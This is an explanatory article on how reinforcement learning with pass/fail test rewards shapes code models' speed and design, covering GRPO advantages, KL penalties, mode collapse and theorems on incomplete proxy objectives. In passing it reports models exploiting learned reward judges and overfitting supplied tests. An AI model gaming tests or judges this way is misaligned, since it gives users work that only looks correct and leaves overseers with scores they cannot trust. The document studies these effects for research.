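# Why code models trained by reinforcement learning neglect speed and design, and what this shows about optimisation pressure

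## What is a code model rewarded for in training, and what does the reward leave out?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs, usually from a description in ordinary language. Developers finish training it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming task, software scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from tests, which run the program on known inputs and compare its output with the right answers. A program that passes earns the reward whether it takes a millisecond or a second, and even if a colleague couldn't maintain it.

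Programmers still care about speed and design, and many complain that code models neglect them. "Neglect" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. Training may leave a quality unchanged. The quality may drift up or down although the reward doesn't push it either way. Or training may lead the model to give up speed or clarity to pass more tests.

### The stages of training

Training starts with imitation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large collection of text. *CWM* (2025) describes an open code model from Meta with 32 billion parameters. Meta pretrained it on 8 trillion tokens, about 30 per cent of them code, then "mid-trained" it on 5 trillion tokens of more specialised material, such as GitHub pull requests and line-by-line records of running Python programs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then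 imitated worked examples of instructions and solutions, using 100 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning began after that, on coding contests, mathematics and software engineering.

By that point the model has learned good and bad habits from a great many programmers. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over the outputs it may write for a task. The starting policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning, already gives some probability to both fast and slow programs, and to both tidy and tangled code.

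Newer pipelines have more stages. NVIDIA mid-trained the larger model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering data from whole repositories, commit histories and build logs. It then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed by two kinds of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces this second model with a program that checks each output, as *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) explains; for code, the program is typically a test suite. Meta left RLHF out of CWM's training because it had no plans for a general chatbot.

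### One step of RLVR

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a typical set-up. Each step takes 64 programming problems and samples 16 programs for each from the current policy, 1,024 programs in all. The training software runs every program on the tests for its problem and computes a reward. Under the standard pass/fail reward, for a task x and a program y:

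R(x, y) = 1 if y passes every test for x, and 0 otherwise.

The same rule applies to much larger tasks. In one stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), each attempt took place in a container holding a real code repository. The model worked there as an agent until it produced a patch. The repository's tests were then run on the result, and the reward was again binary.

An alternative to pass/fail reward is to reward the share of tests passed, which gives the model something to learn from when no attempt is fully right. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models and found no reliable gain from using the pass rate. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, solved 46.4 per cent of held-out problems on a first attempt after pass/fail training and 44.2 per cent after pass-rate training. The choice makes little difference to speed and design, since both rewards depend only on test results.

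The reward then has to become a change in the model. The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same task. If r_i is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in the group, the answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ.

Suppose 4 of 16 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one program passes, its advantage rises to about +3.87. If all 16 pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The update raises the probability of programs with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. Every token in a program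 has the same advantage, so a clumsy variable name in a passing program gets as much credit as the line that solved the problem.

The original form of GRPO also penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, often the starting policy. This penalty is the only term in the objective that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, including behaviour that no test measures. DeepSeekMath weighted the penalty at 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later model from the same company, at 0.001. Li and colleagues dropped it, and *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) drops both the penalty and the division by σ.

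### Two programs with the same reward

Take a simple task: decide whether a list contains a duplicate. One solution compares every pair of items.

```python
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Another remembers the items it has already met.

```python
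def has_duplicate(items):
    seen = set()
    for item in items:
        if item in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(item)
    return False
```

On a list of ten different numbers the nested loops make 45 comparisons and the set version makes ten lookups. Nobody would notice the difference. On 100,000 different numbers the loops make about 5 billion comparisons, which takes minutes in Python, while the set version still finishes in a fraction of a second. If the tests contain only short lists of numbers, both programs pass, both earn 1, and GRPO assigns both the same advantage. (The set version does not win on every count. It needs extra memory that grows with the list, and it crashes on items that Python cannot place in a set, such as other lists.)

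Many test suites impose a time limit, and a correct program is rewarded only if it finishes within that limit. Any further speed-up adds nothing to the reward. If the limit is two seconds, a correct program that takes 2.1 seconds gets a reward of 0, while correct programs that take 1.9 seconds and 0.02 seconds both get 1.

Whether a slow program passes depends on the size of the test inputs as much as on the time limit. Nested loops over 1,000 items make at most 499,500 comparisons and would easily finish within two seconds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) varied the input size in an experiment. Their reward is 1 if a program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k, with k running from 2 to 6 and a final setting that uses all the tests. Brute force can earn the reward when k is low, but at high k the program needs an algorithm whose running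 time grows slowly with the input.

How much the reward depends on speed therefore varies between tasks. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data included 17,000 contest problems with hidden tests of both correctness and performance. When a problem's original tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs, and told it to make the inputs large enough to push bad solutions past the time limit. The data also included 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub issues, for which DeepSeek describes only a requirement that the corrected code pass its unit tests.

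### The qualities at stake

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) uses terms from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. It treats correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately instead of combining them into one score.

| Quality | Meaning | Influence on a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The program gives the right output for every valid input | Direct, as far as the tests reach |
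| Runtime | How long the program takes, and how fast that time grows with the input | Only at a time limit |
| Memory | How much storage the program needs while it runs | Only at a memory limit |
| Readability | How easily a person can follow the names, layout and logic | None |
| Architecture | How the program divides its work among functions, files and modules, and so what a later change will cost | None |
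| Security | How well the program withstands misuse | None, unless a test attacks it |

Readability and architecture need separate rows because every function in a program may read well while the same business rule is copied into nine files. Tests can still affect the last three qualities indirectly, for instance if tangled code is harder to get right, but the reward contains no term for them. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) write in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* that rewards from tests "lack any notion of software quality".

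### Why tests won

Tests are automatic and easy to run, and their results are hard to dispute. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommend using the result of running the code as the main reward for code generation wherever tests exist. That result does not depend on another model's opinion, whereas a learned judge may drift as models change. DeepSeek similarly kept learned judges out of reasoning and coding tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining the judge takes computing power. Passing a test is evidence only about the inputs in that test. Li and colleagues note that pass-rate rewards can reinforce brute-force shortcuts and programs that overfit the supplied tests.

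Timing noise complicates adding runtime to the reward, even though runtime ought to be the easiest addition because a clock can measure it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that for programs that finish almost immediately, finer timing mostly adds noise to the reward.

Design is even harder to score, because no single run of a program reveals it. Robeyns and Aitchison had to build a score from static analysers, tools that inspect code without running it and flag problems such as unused functions, missing documentation or files of more than 1,000 lines. They weighted each finding by severity, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical flaw, added the weights to get W, and set the quality score at 1 / (1 + W). A program with no findings scores 1. One critical flaw lowers the score to about 0.09, as do ten low-severity findings with a weight of 1 each. Reasonable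 engineers would disagree about whether these should count equally, a question that a pass/fail reward avoids. The findings also don't show whether the modules divide the work sensibly, because that depends on changes nobody has asked for yet.

### Unrewarded and unrequested

A prompt can also leave out a quality. A user who asks for "a function that checks a list for duplicates" has not asked for speed, so speed is an unrequested quality, whether or not training rewarded it. An unrewarded quality is one that the training reward does not measure, whether or not the user asks for it. In a contest problem with a stated time limit, speed is a requested quality, and large hidden tests reward it up to that limit. A firm that asks for a billing system with cleanly separated modules is requesting architecture, which the model's training reward may well never have measured.

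A slow answer to a prompt that doesn't mention speed does not show that the reward is at fault, because the model may have been able to write a faster version but had no cue to do so. To test the reward's effect, the prompt should at least ask for speed explicitly. A better test is to train copies of one model on different rewards and give them the same prompts.

Most models train on several rewards, so a quality that one reward leaves out may be covered by another. DeepSeek-R1 trained on learned preferences in its second stage of reinforcement learning, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, and the prompts used to train its helpfulness judge were all non-reasoning questions. Its coding tasks kept their rule-based reward. NVIDIA used a learned judge throughout the multi-task reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Super and again in a separate final stage, which gave preferences about code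 more opportunity to influence the model.

We know this because these developers published it. The leading laboratories do not publish the full rewards for their commercial models, including which tests they run, how large the inputs are, and whether a second model grades style (the little they have disclosed about quality rewards is discussed later). *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) also notes that technical reports on coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and Composer 2 describe mid-training at a high level but rarely explain how developers built, filtered and weighted the data. These gaps make it hard for outsiders to trace a model's behaviour to its cause. When a commercial model writes nested loops where a set would do, the cause may be the code in pretraining, the examples in fine-tuning, the reward or the prompt, and outsiders can only infer that it was the reward.

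In controlled experiments, Zheng and colleagues started with models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, to isolate the latter's effect. The models had 7 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on contest problems, so the results may not apply to commercial coding agents.

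## What happens during training to a quality that earns no reward?

A pass/fail reward doesn't measure speed, but training on it can still make a model's programs faster or slower on average. The direction depends on how often fast and slow programs pass, and on which kind the model wrote more often before training. We can work out the effect by hand if we treat each program as a separate option whose probability training can raise or lower. Real networks are more complicated, which sometimes changes the answer.

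### One group of eight programs

Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for one task and five of them pass. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each passing program has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each failing one has about −1.29. If two of the passing programs use a fast algorithm and the other three use nested loops, all five still get +0.77.

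The programs with nested loops still get more credit in total than the fast ones, because the model wrote more of them. The three with nested loops have a combined weight of about 2.32, compared with 1.55 for the two fast ones.

The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight programs pass, since every advantage is then zero. This is a missed opportunity to compare programs on qualities like speed and design, the only ways in which eight correct programs differ. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, point out that only the KL penalty, if there is one, then affects the update. They keep sampling until they have a full batch of samples with non-zero advantages, and Zheng and colleagues also skip groups in which every advantage is zero. The model's behaviour on a skipped task can still change, because the same weights produce its programs for every task.

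### What a KL penalty preserves

Many reinforcement learning recipes combine the reward with a KL penalty. For a given task, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a program drawn from π, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the proof adds that constraint with a multiplier λ and sets the derivative for each program to zero:

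R(y) − β (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy is the starting policy with each program's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward.

Now compare two programs, a and b, for the same task:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β).

If both pass, their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same for any β above zero. In this sense, a reward can have no effect on a quality. A model that wrote nested loops three times as often as the set-based version will still do so after training, provided that both always pass. Both become more common, because they share the probability that the failing programs lose.

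The ratio of a passing program's probability to a failing program's changes by a factor of exp(1/β). DeepSeekMath uses β = 0.04, which makes this factor about 72 billion. Its β is not strictly comparable because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but all passing programs in a group still receive the same rescaled reward, so it cancels in the ratio between any two of them.

The result describes an ideal end point. It assumes that training reaches that point and that the policy can set each program's probability independently of the others.

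### When slow programs pass more often

In this ideal case, programs that pass keep the same odds relative to each other, but the average program can still become slower. In a hypothetical example, a model uses brute force in 70 per cent of its samples for a task, and half of those programs pass. The other 30 per cent try an efficient method that is harder to get right, and only a fifth of them pass.

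Out of 100 samples, 35 brute-force programs and 6 efficient ones pass. If training keeps only the passes, brute force makes up 35 of the 41 programs kept, or 85 per cent. Brute force gained because it was easier to write correctly and the reward did not depend on speed.

Now add large tests that cut brute force's pass rate to 5 per cent and leave the efficient method's at 20 per cent. Of 100 samples, 3.5 brute-force programs pass on average, and 6 efficient ones, so the efficient method rises from 30 to 63 per cent. The reward is still 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. (A later section covers what happened when researchers varied the tests for real models.)

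The same reasoning works for any quality that one can measure. If Q is the quality and training keeps only passing programs, then

change in average Q = Cov(Q, R) / average R,

where the covariance and the average reward come from the starting policy's own samples. For the small tests, let Q be 1 for brute force and 0 otherwise. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.70 × 0.41 = 0.063, and dividing by the pass rate of 0.41 gives a rise of 15 percentage points, from 70 to 85. A quality stays put on average only if it has no correlation with passing. That gives a cheap forecast of what training will do to, say, function length or the number of comments: sample some programs before training, run the tests, and see whether the ones that pass differ from the rest.

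Keeping only the samples that pass is also the smallest change that gives a perfect score. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, among all distributions that always pass, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that produced the samples. So even the smallest change that removes every failure can shift a model towards slow code.

But the filter applies only if training can separate brute-force programs that will pass from those that will fail, and a model may not have that much control. It may settle on a method and then get the details right or wrong partly by luck. In that case, training can adjust only how often the model picks each method, so the reward for a method is its pass rate and the exponential formula applies to methods instead of programs. With the small tests and β = 0.04, the odds of brute force grow by a factor of exp((0.5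 − 0.2) / 0.04), or about 1,800, from 2.3:1 to roughly 4,200:1.

| Tests | Pass rate: brute force, efficient | Brute force before training | After keeping only passing programs | If training can only choose the method (β = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50%, 20% | 70% | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| Large | 5%, 20% | 70% | 37% | 5% |

In the last column, the model gives up the efficient method, which raises its pass rate on the small tests from 41 to almost 50 per cent but makes its programs slower. The filter reaches 100 per cent while keeping every efficient program that works. Which of the two is more realistic depends on how finely the model can distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, and that surely varies with the task and the model.

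A KL penalty does little to protect such a quality. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a penalty that measures divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting policy to the trained one, and also treats the policy as a choice among strategies. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β(1 − ν)/Δ of the probability, where ν is the best strategy's starting share. With β = 0.04, ν = 0.7 and Δ = 0.3, the efficient method would keep no more than 4 per cent of the probability.

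### Without a penalty, the commoner program gains

Like Li and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues train without a KL penalty, and they keep no reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues also set the penalty to zero in their language-model runs, while He and colleagues keep a small one, with a weight of 0.02.

Without the penalty, the reward does not determine how often the model should write each passing program. A policy that always writes nested loops and one that always writes the set version both score 1 if both programs pass. How often the trained model writes each one therefore depends on how training unfolds.

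The simplest model of that route gives every possible program i its own score z_i, and turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). The average reward is r̄ = Σ p_k r_k. Its derivative with respect to one score is

∂r̄ / ∂z_i = p_i (r_i − r̄).

Plain gradient ascent raises each score at that rate. The log of the odds between two programs is the difference between their scores, log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j, so

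d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i (r_i − r̄) − p_j (r_j − r̄).

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a theorem. If both programs pass, both rewards are 1 and the expression simplifies to

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = (p_i − p_j)(1 − r̄).

The right-hand side is positive whenever program i is the more common one and the model still assigns some probability to failing programs. The more common program's lead then grows even though the rewards are equal because, as in the group of eight, the model samples it more often and it therefore receives more of the credit.

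Suppose that a model writes a slow passing program 30 per cent of the time, a fast passing program 10 per cent of the time and one failing program 60 per cent of the time. The odds of the slow program over the fast one start at 3 to 1. Solving the equations for these three options gives odds of about 8 to 1 when the pass rate reaches 90 per cent, and 24 to 1 at 99 per cent. The fast program's share of all passes falls from 25 per cent to 4 per cent, even though it never earns less than the slow one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change how quickly this shift happens but not the path it follows, because it rescales every change in the scores by the same factor.

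This process does not favour slow code as such. If a model already usually uses a set, the faster method, to check a list for duplicates, the same process will entrench that method.

A real training run with a pass/fail reward need not collapse onto a few outcomes, although Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable. The factor (1 − r̄) shrinks as failures disappear, which slows the drift, so a run that ends at a pass rate of 90 per cent makes the rarer program rarer still but does not eliminate it. Their theorem also requires the objective to remain expected reward. A KL penalty inside the objective breaks that condition, and the optimum then preserves the original odds between passing programs, although they write that the theorem holds regardless of KL regularisation. Elsewhere they describe the penalty as opposing the collapse, which seems more accurate. *Rate or Fate?* (2026)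 reaches a related conclusion in an idealised model of training with unreliable rewards, where any penalty above zero stops the policy from collapsing entirely onto bad answers, although with a very weak penalty it may end up extremely close.

*RL's Razor* appears to contradict the theorem above. It proves that policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward converges, without any penalty, to the always-passing policy nearest the starting one. In the example, that policy would keep the odds at 3 to 1. The results differ because the two proofs idealise a training step differently. In the proof by Shenfeld and colleagues, each round filters out the failures and then refits the policy to what is left, either completely or with errors that add up to a finite total. A complete refit reproduces the 3 to 1 mixture. Sinha and colleagues instead take very small steps up the gradient, which favour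 the more common program while some failures remain.

Actual training also takes small steps, which favours the second account. But it changes weights that all programs share, and neither proof fully covers that. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally lack the geometry their convergence proof needs, and they offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

### Do rare correct answers lose out in practice?

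He and colleagues looked for this effect in mathematical proofs. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step, and gave a reward of 1 for any valid proof. The model made 32 attempts at each of about 9,600 theorems. For the first 800 problems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model, then checked whether training had made each one more likely. Training usually raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the least likely correct proofs.

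Training made the model clearly more likely to find a proof when given up to 16 attempts, but the starting model did better when given hundreds. The number of distinct proofs per training step also fell.

The softmax equation predicts something like this but can't fully explain it, because every proof in the comparison had appeared in a training group and been rewarded, yet the rare ones still did not become more likely. He and colleagues note that GRPO's loss does not itself favour likely answers, and suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the loss into changes in the weights. One of their remedies is consistent with this. GRPO stops reinforcing an answer once its probability has risen by a set proportion, so when they took several optimisation steps on each batch, the common proofs reached that limit early and the later steps reinforced the rare ones.

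Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.02 to 0.10 stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts, but the rare proofs still didn't become more likely. The pattern reversed when the stronger penalty was combined with a second optimisation pass and a cut of up to a quarter in the reward for the most likely correct proofs. That version solved 8,065 of the training problems during its run, against 7,860 for standard GRPO. For code, a similar change to the reward would help a fast algorithm only where fast algorithms are rare, and it would help a rare, badly written program just as much.

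Sinha and colleagues found a starker case in a toy problem, a grid with several regions of equally high reward. GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even with an added term to encourage exploration. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, training recovered all the regions.

*CoRPO* (2025) cites experiments in which reinforcing only correct answers reduced variety, while penalising only wrong answers worked well for both small and large numbers of attempts. In the simple softmax model, the two methods have the same expected effect, because raising the total probability of passing is the same as lowering the total probability of failing. The difference must come from something the model leaves out, such as the small number of samples in each group or the shared weights.

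None of this work measured how fast programs run. It makes it plausible that training loses rare fast algorithms, especially in models that start out writing mostly brute force. However, proofs of up to 512 tokens are very different from code written after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and He and colleagues warn that GRPO may behave differently with long reasoning.

### How GRPO changes length by accident

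A pass/fail reward also omits length, but the original version of GRPO still affects it because the formula averages each answer's contribution over its tokens. In the earlier group of eight, each token in a passing answer of 200 tokens gets a weight of 0.77 / 200, or about 0.0039, while each token in a passing answer of 800 tokens gets about 0.0010. Short passing answers therefore receive stronger reinforcement per token. Each token in a failing answer of 200 tokens gets about −0.0065, but in one of 800 tokens only about −0.0016, so long failing answers receive a weaker penalty per token.

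Whether answers grow or shrink overall depends on the mix of passes and failures. On hard tasks, where most attempts fail, the weak penalty on long failures matters more. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* reports that averaging by length punishes long wrong answers too little and rewards long, successful reasoning too little. Its recipe divides by a fixed 32,768 tokens instead.

The recipe also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, following an analysis by Liu and colleagues (2025), who proposed a corrected version of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, which Zheng and colleagues also use. That division gives extra weight to tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. If one program in eight passes, the passing program's advantage is 0.875 without the division and about 2.65 with it. If five in eight pass, each passing program's advantage is 0.375 without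 the division and about 0.77 with it.

The length bias mostly affects how long the model reasons, and doesn't directly push it towards terse or bloated code. This is because the bias applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning. Answers in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* typically ran to about 10,000 tokens, while a function like the duplicate checker takes up well under a hundred.

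### How far training moves the model

These effects would matter less if reinforcement learning hardly changed the model outside the trained skill, and there is good evidence that it changes the model less than further imitation (supervised fine-tuning) does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed almost level. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new skill but lowered the benchmark scores much more.

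The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Like programming, the image task allowed many different policies to score perfectly. The network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Reinforcement learning tended to find a perfect policy close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning moved the network to whichever policy its labels specified, which could be far away.

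To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own current answers (on-policy training), and two learned from answers collected elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the lower rate of forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. On-policy training changes the model less because a model that learns only from its own samples can reinforce only what it already sometimes writes. If it writes the efficient algorithm in 2 per cent of its samples, a group of eight has about a 15 per cent chance of containing one.

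This suggests that much of how a model handles speed and design after RLVR is inherited from the code it imitated earlier. The evidence is indirect, however, because HumanEval scores measure whether programs work and would not show a shift from tidy to tangled code. The models were also small, and none of them trained on programming.

A small overall change also doesn't guarantee a small change in any particular quality. The model in the earlier example starts with 30 per cent slow passes, 10 per cent fast passes and 60 per cent failures. To pass every time, it must move by a KL divergence of at least log(1 / 0.4), or about 0.92, measured from the trained policy to the starting one. A policy that always passes at that minimum divergence keeps the ratio of slow to fast passes at 3 to 1. Raising that ratio to 24 to 1 adds only about 0.16 to the divergence, but cuts fast programs from one pass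 in four to one in twenty-five.

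## Does theory predict that an omitted quality is ignored or pushed to an extreme?

Sampling, averaging and KL penalties can each shift a quality that the reward leaves out. A more general argument, which does not depend on these details, is that any process that optimises hard for some of the things people value will tend to ruin the others.

The best-known argument that an omitted quality is pushed to an extreme comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a reply to Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014), Russell wrote that when a system optimises a function of n variables, but the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to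 the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Russell had capable decision-makers in mind. In another part of the comment, quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research centre at Oxford, he describes the main concern as machines that make high-quality decisions in pursuit of a utility function that the human designer may have specified badly. A code model in training is a different case, and the word "often" allows for exceptions.

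### Why an omitted variable would move at all

Let x be a quality that the objective measures and y one that it leaves out. Both draw on a limited budget B, and g(x, y) is how much of it they use. The optimiser maximises f(x) subject to g(x, y) ≤ B. The standard method is to combine the two in one expression,

f(x) − λ (g(x, y) − B),

where λ is the extra reward that one more unit of budget would bring. The derivative of this expression with respect to y is −λ · ∂g/∂y, and its sign determines what happens to the omitted quality.

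If y uses none of the budget, the derivative is zero and changing y does not affect the objective. This is probably true of a loop variable's name. The derivative is also zero if some of the budget is left over, because λ is then zero. On an easy task, a model may be able to write a correct, fast and tidy program without using the whole budget.

If the budget is tight and y uses some of it, the derivative is negative. Reducing y then always frees some of the budget for x, so the best solution sets y to its lower limit. Russell's claim describes this case.

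An omitted quality moves to the level that makes the reward easiest to get, which is an extreme only if the reward keeps getting easier to get all the way there. For some qualities, that level is somewhere in the middle. Very terse programs and very long ones are probably both harder to get right than programs of moderate length, so a reward for passing tests would pull programs towards whatever length passes most easily.

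In everyday life, people leave most of what they want unsaid and seldom regret it. The things they don't mention usually improve along with what they asked for or hardly change. A programmer who fixes a bug correctly tends to leave the code in reasonable shape, partly because both take the same skill. Harder optimisation is riskier because it finds unusual solutions, which may satisfy the request without preserving the qualities left unsaid.

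### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns this intuition into a formal model. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and people's true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are feasible. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

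A designer then gives a machine a proxy, a function that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine moves through feasible states to bring the proxy as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on one state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement, gives the proof. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the best one.

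This alone doesn't mean that people end up worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The second theorem gives a condition under which the losses can grow without limit. For any level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

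If this condition holds for every u, then no incomplete proxy is safe. For any level of utility, optimising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of some omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

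(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained by spending a little more of the budget on it. Compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, if U and C are both sums of a separate term for each attribute, and if the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive amount.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its proxy covers advertising revenue and engagement quality, but its designers also care about diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. In a simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

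The best feasible state gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. The state that maximises the proxy gives the two rewarded attributes about 7.07 each and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.1. The loss stops there because the square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The example therefore breaks the model's assumption that less of an attribute always frees resources, so the loss it shows is limited.

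### A worked example with two qualities

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a simpler case with two attributes, x and y, and true utility x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero. The budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before.

Suppose x is correctness and y is speed, both on arbitrary scales, and the reward depends only on x. The starting point is x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of budget.

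| Stage | x (rewarded) | y (omitted) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the spare budget on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Cut y to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cut y to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Cut y to its floor | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| If y could fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

At first, correctness rises without any loss of speed. Once the spare budget runs out, each further gain in correctness reduces speed, and the speed lost per unit of correctness steadily grows. Giving up the last unit of speed above the floor raises correctness by only 0.08.

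The final row shows that a limited gain can come with an unlimited loss. Even with no floor under y, x could never exceed 4.32, the base-2 logarithm of 20. Each further cut in speed would still raise x slightly, so an optimiser that maximises only x would keep cutting speed.

Both theorems assume that the proxy keeps rising as a rewarded attribute grows. A pass/fail reward on a single program stops rising once the program passes, so a modest passing threshold removes much of the pressure towards extremes. Suppose a program passes whenever x is at least 3.5. A model that starts at (3, 3) can raise x to 3.5 and keep y at 3, and the reward then gives it no reason to go further.

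Uncertainty brings some of it back. If a system aims for a value of 15 and its loss is the squared distance from 15, the expected loss is

E[(v − 15)²] = Var(v) + (E[v] − 15)².

Hitting 15 on average removes only the second term. The system can still gain by making the result more predictable, which may use resources needed elsewhere.

The same thing can happen with tests. Suppose that luck adds to x a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that a program passes if the total is at least 3.5. With x at 3.5, the pass rate is 50 per cent and the budget allows y to reach 3.12. Raising x to 3.8 gives a pass rate of 84 per cent but limits y to 2.60. Raising it to 4.1 gives 98 per cent and limits y to 1.51. In this invented case, gaining the last 14 percentage points reduces speed about twice as much as gaining the 34 before them. If real tasks are similar, the pressure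 to give up speed should be greatest when a model is making a fairly reliable solution very reliable.

### Floors, and whether the loss matters

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm. In one respect it is too weak. If the same example starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 4, fully optimising x raises true utility to 4.25, even though compactness holds. People end up slightly better off because y cannot fall below its floor, and the theorem guarantees a disaster only if that floor is low enough.

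The condition is too strong in another respect, because it rules out any utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Optimising x leads to the same bad state as before, but compactness now fails.

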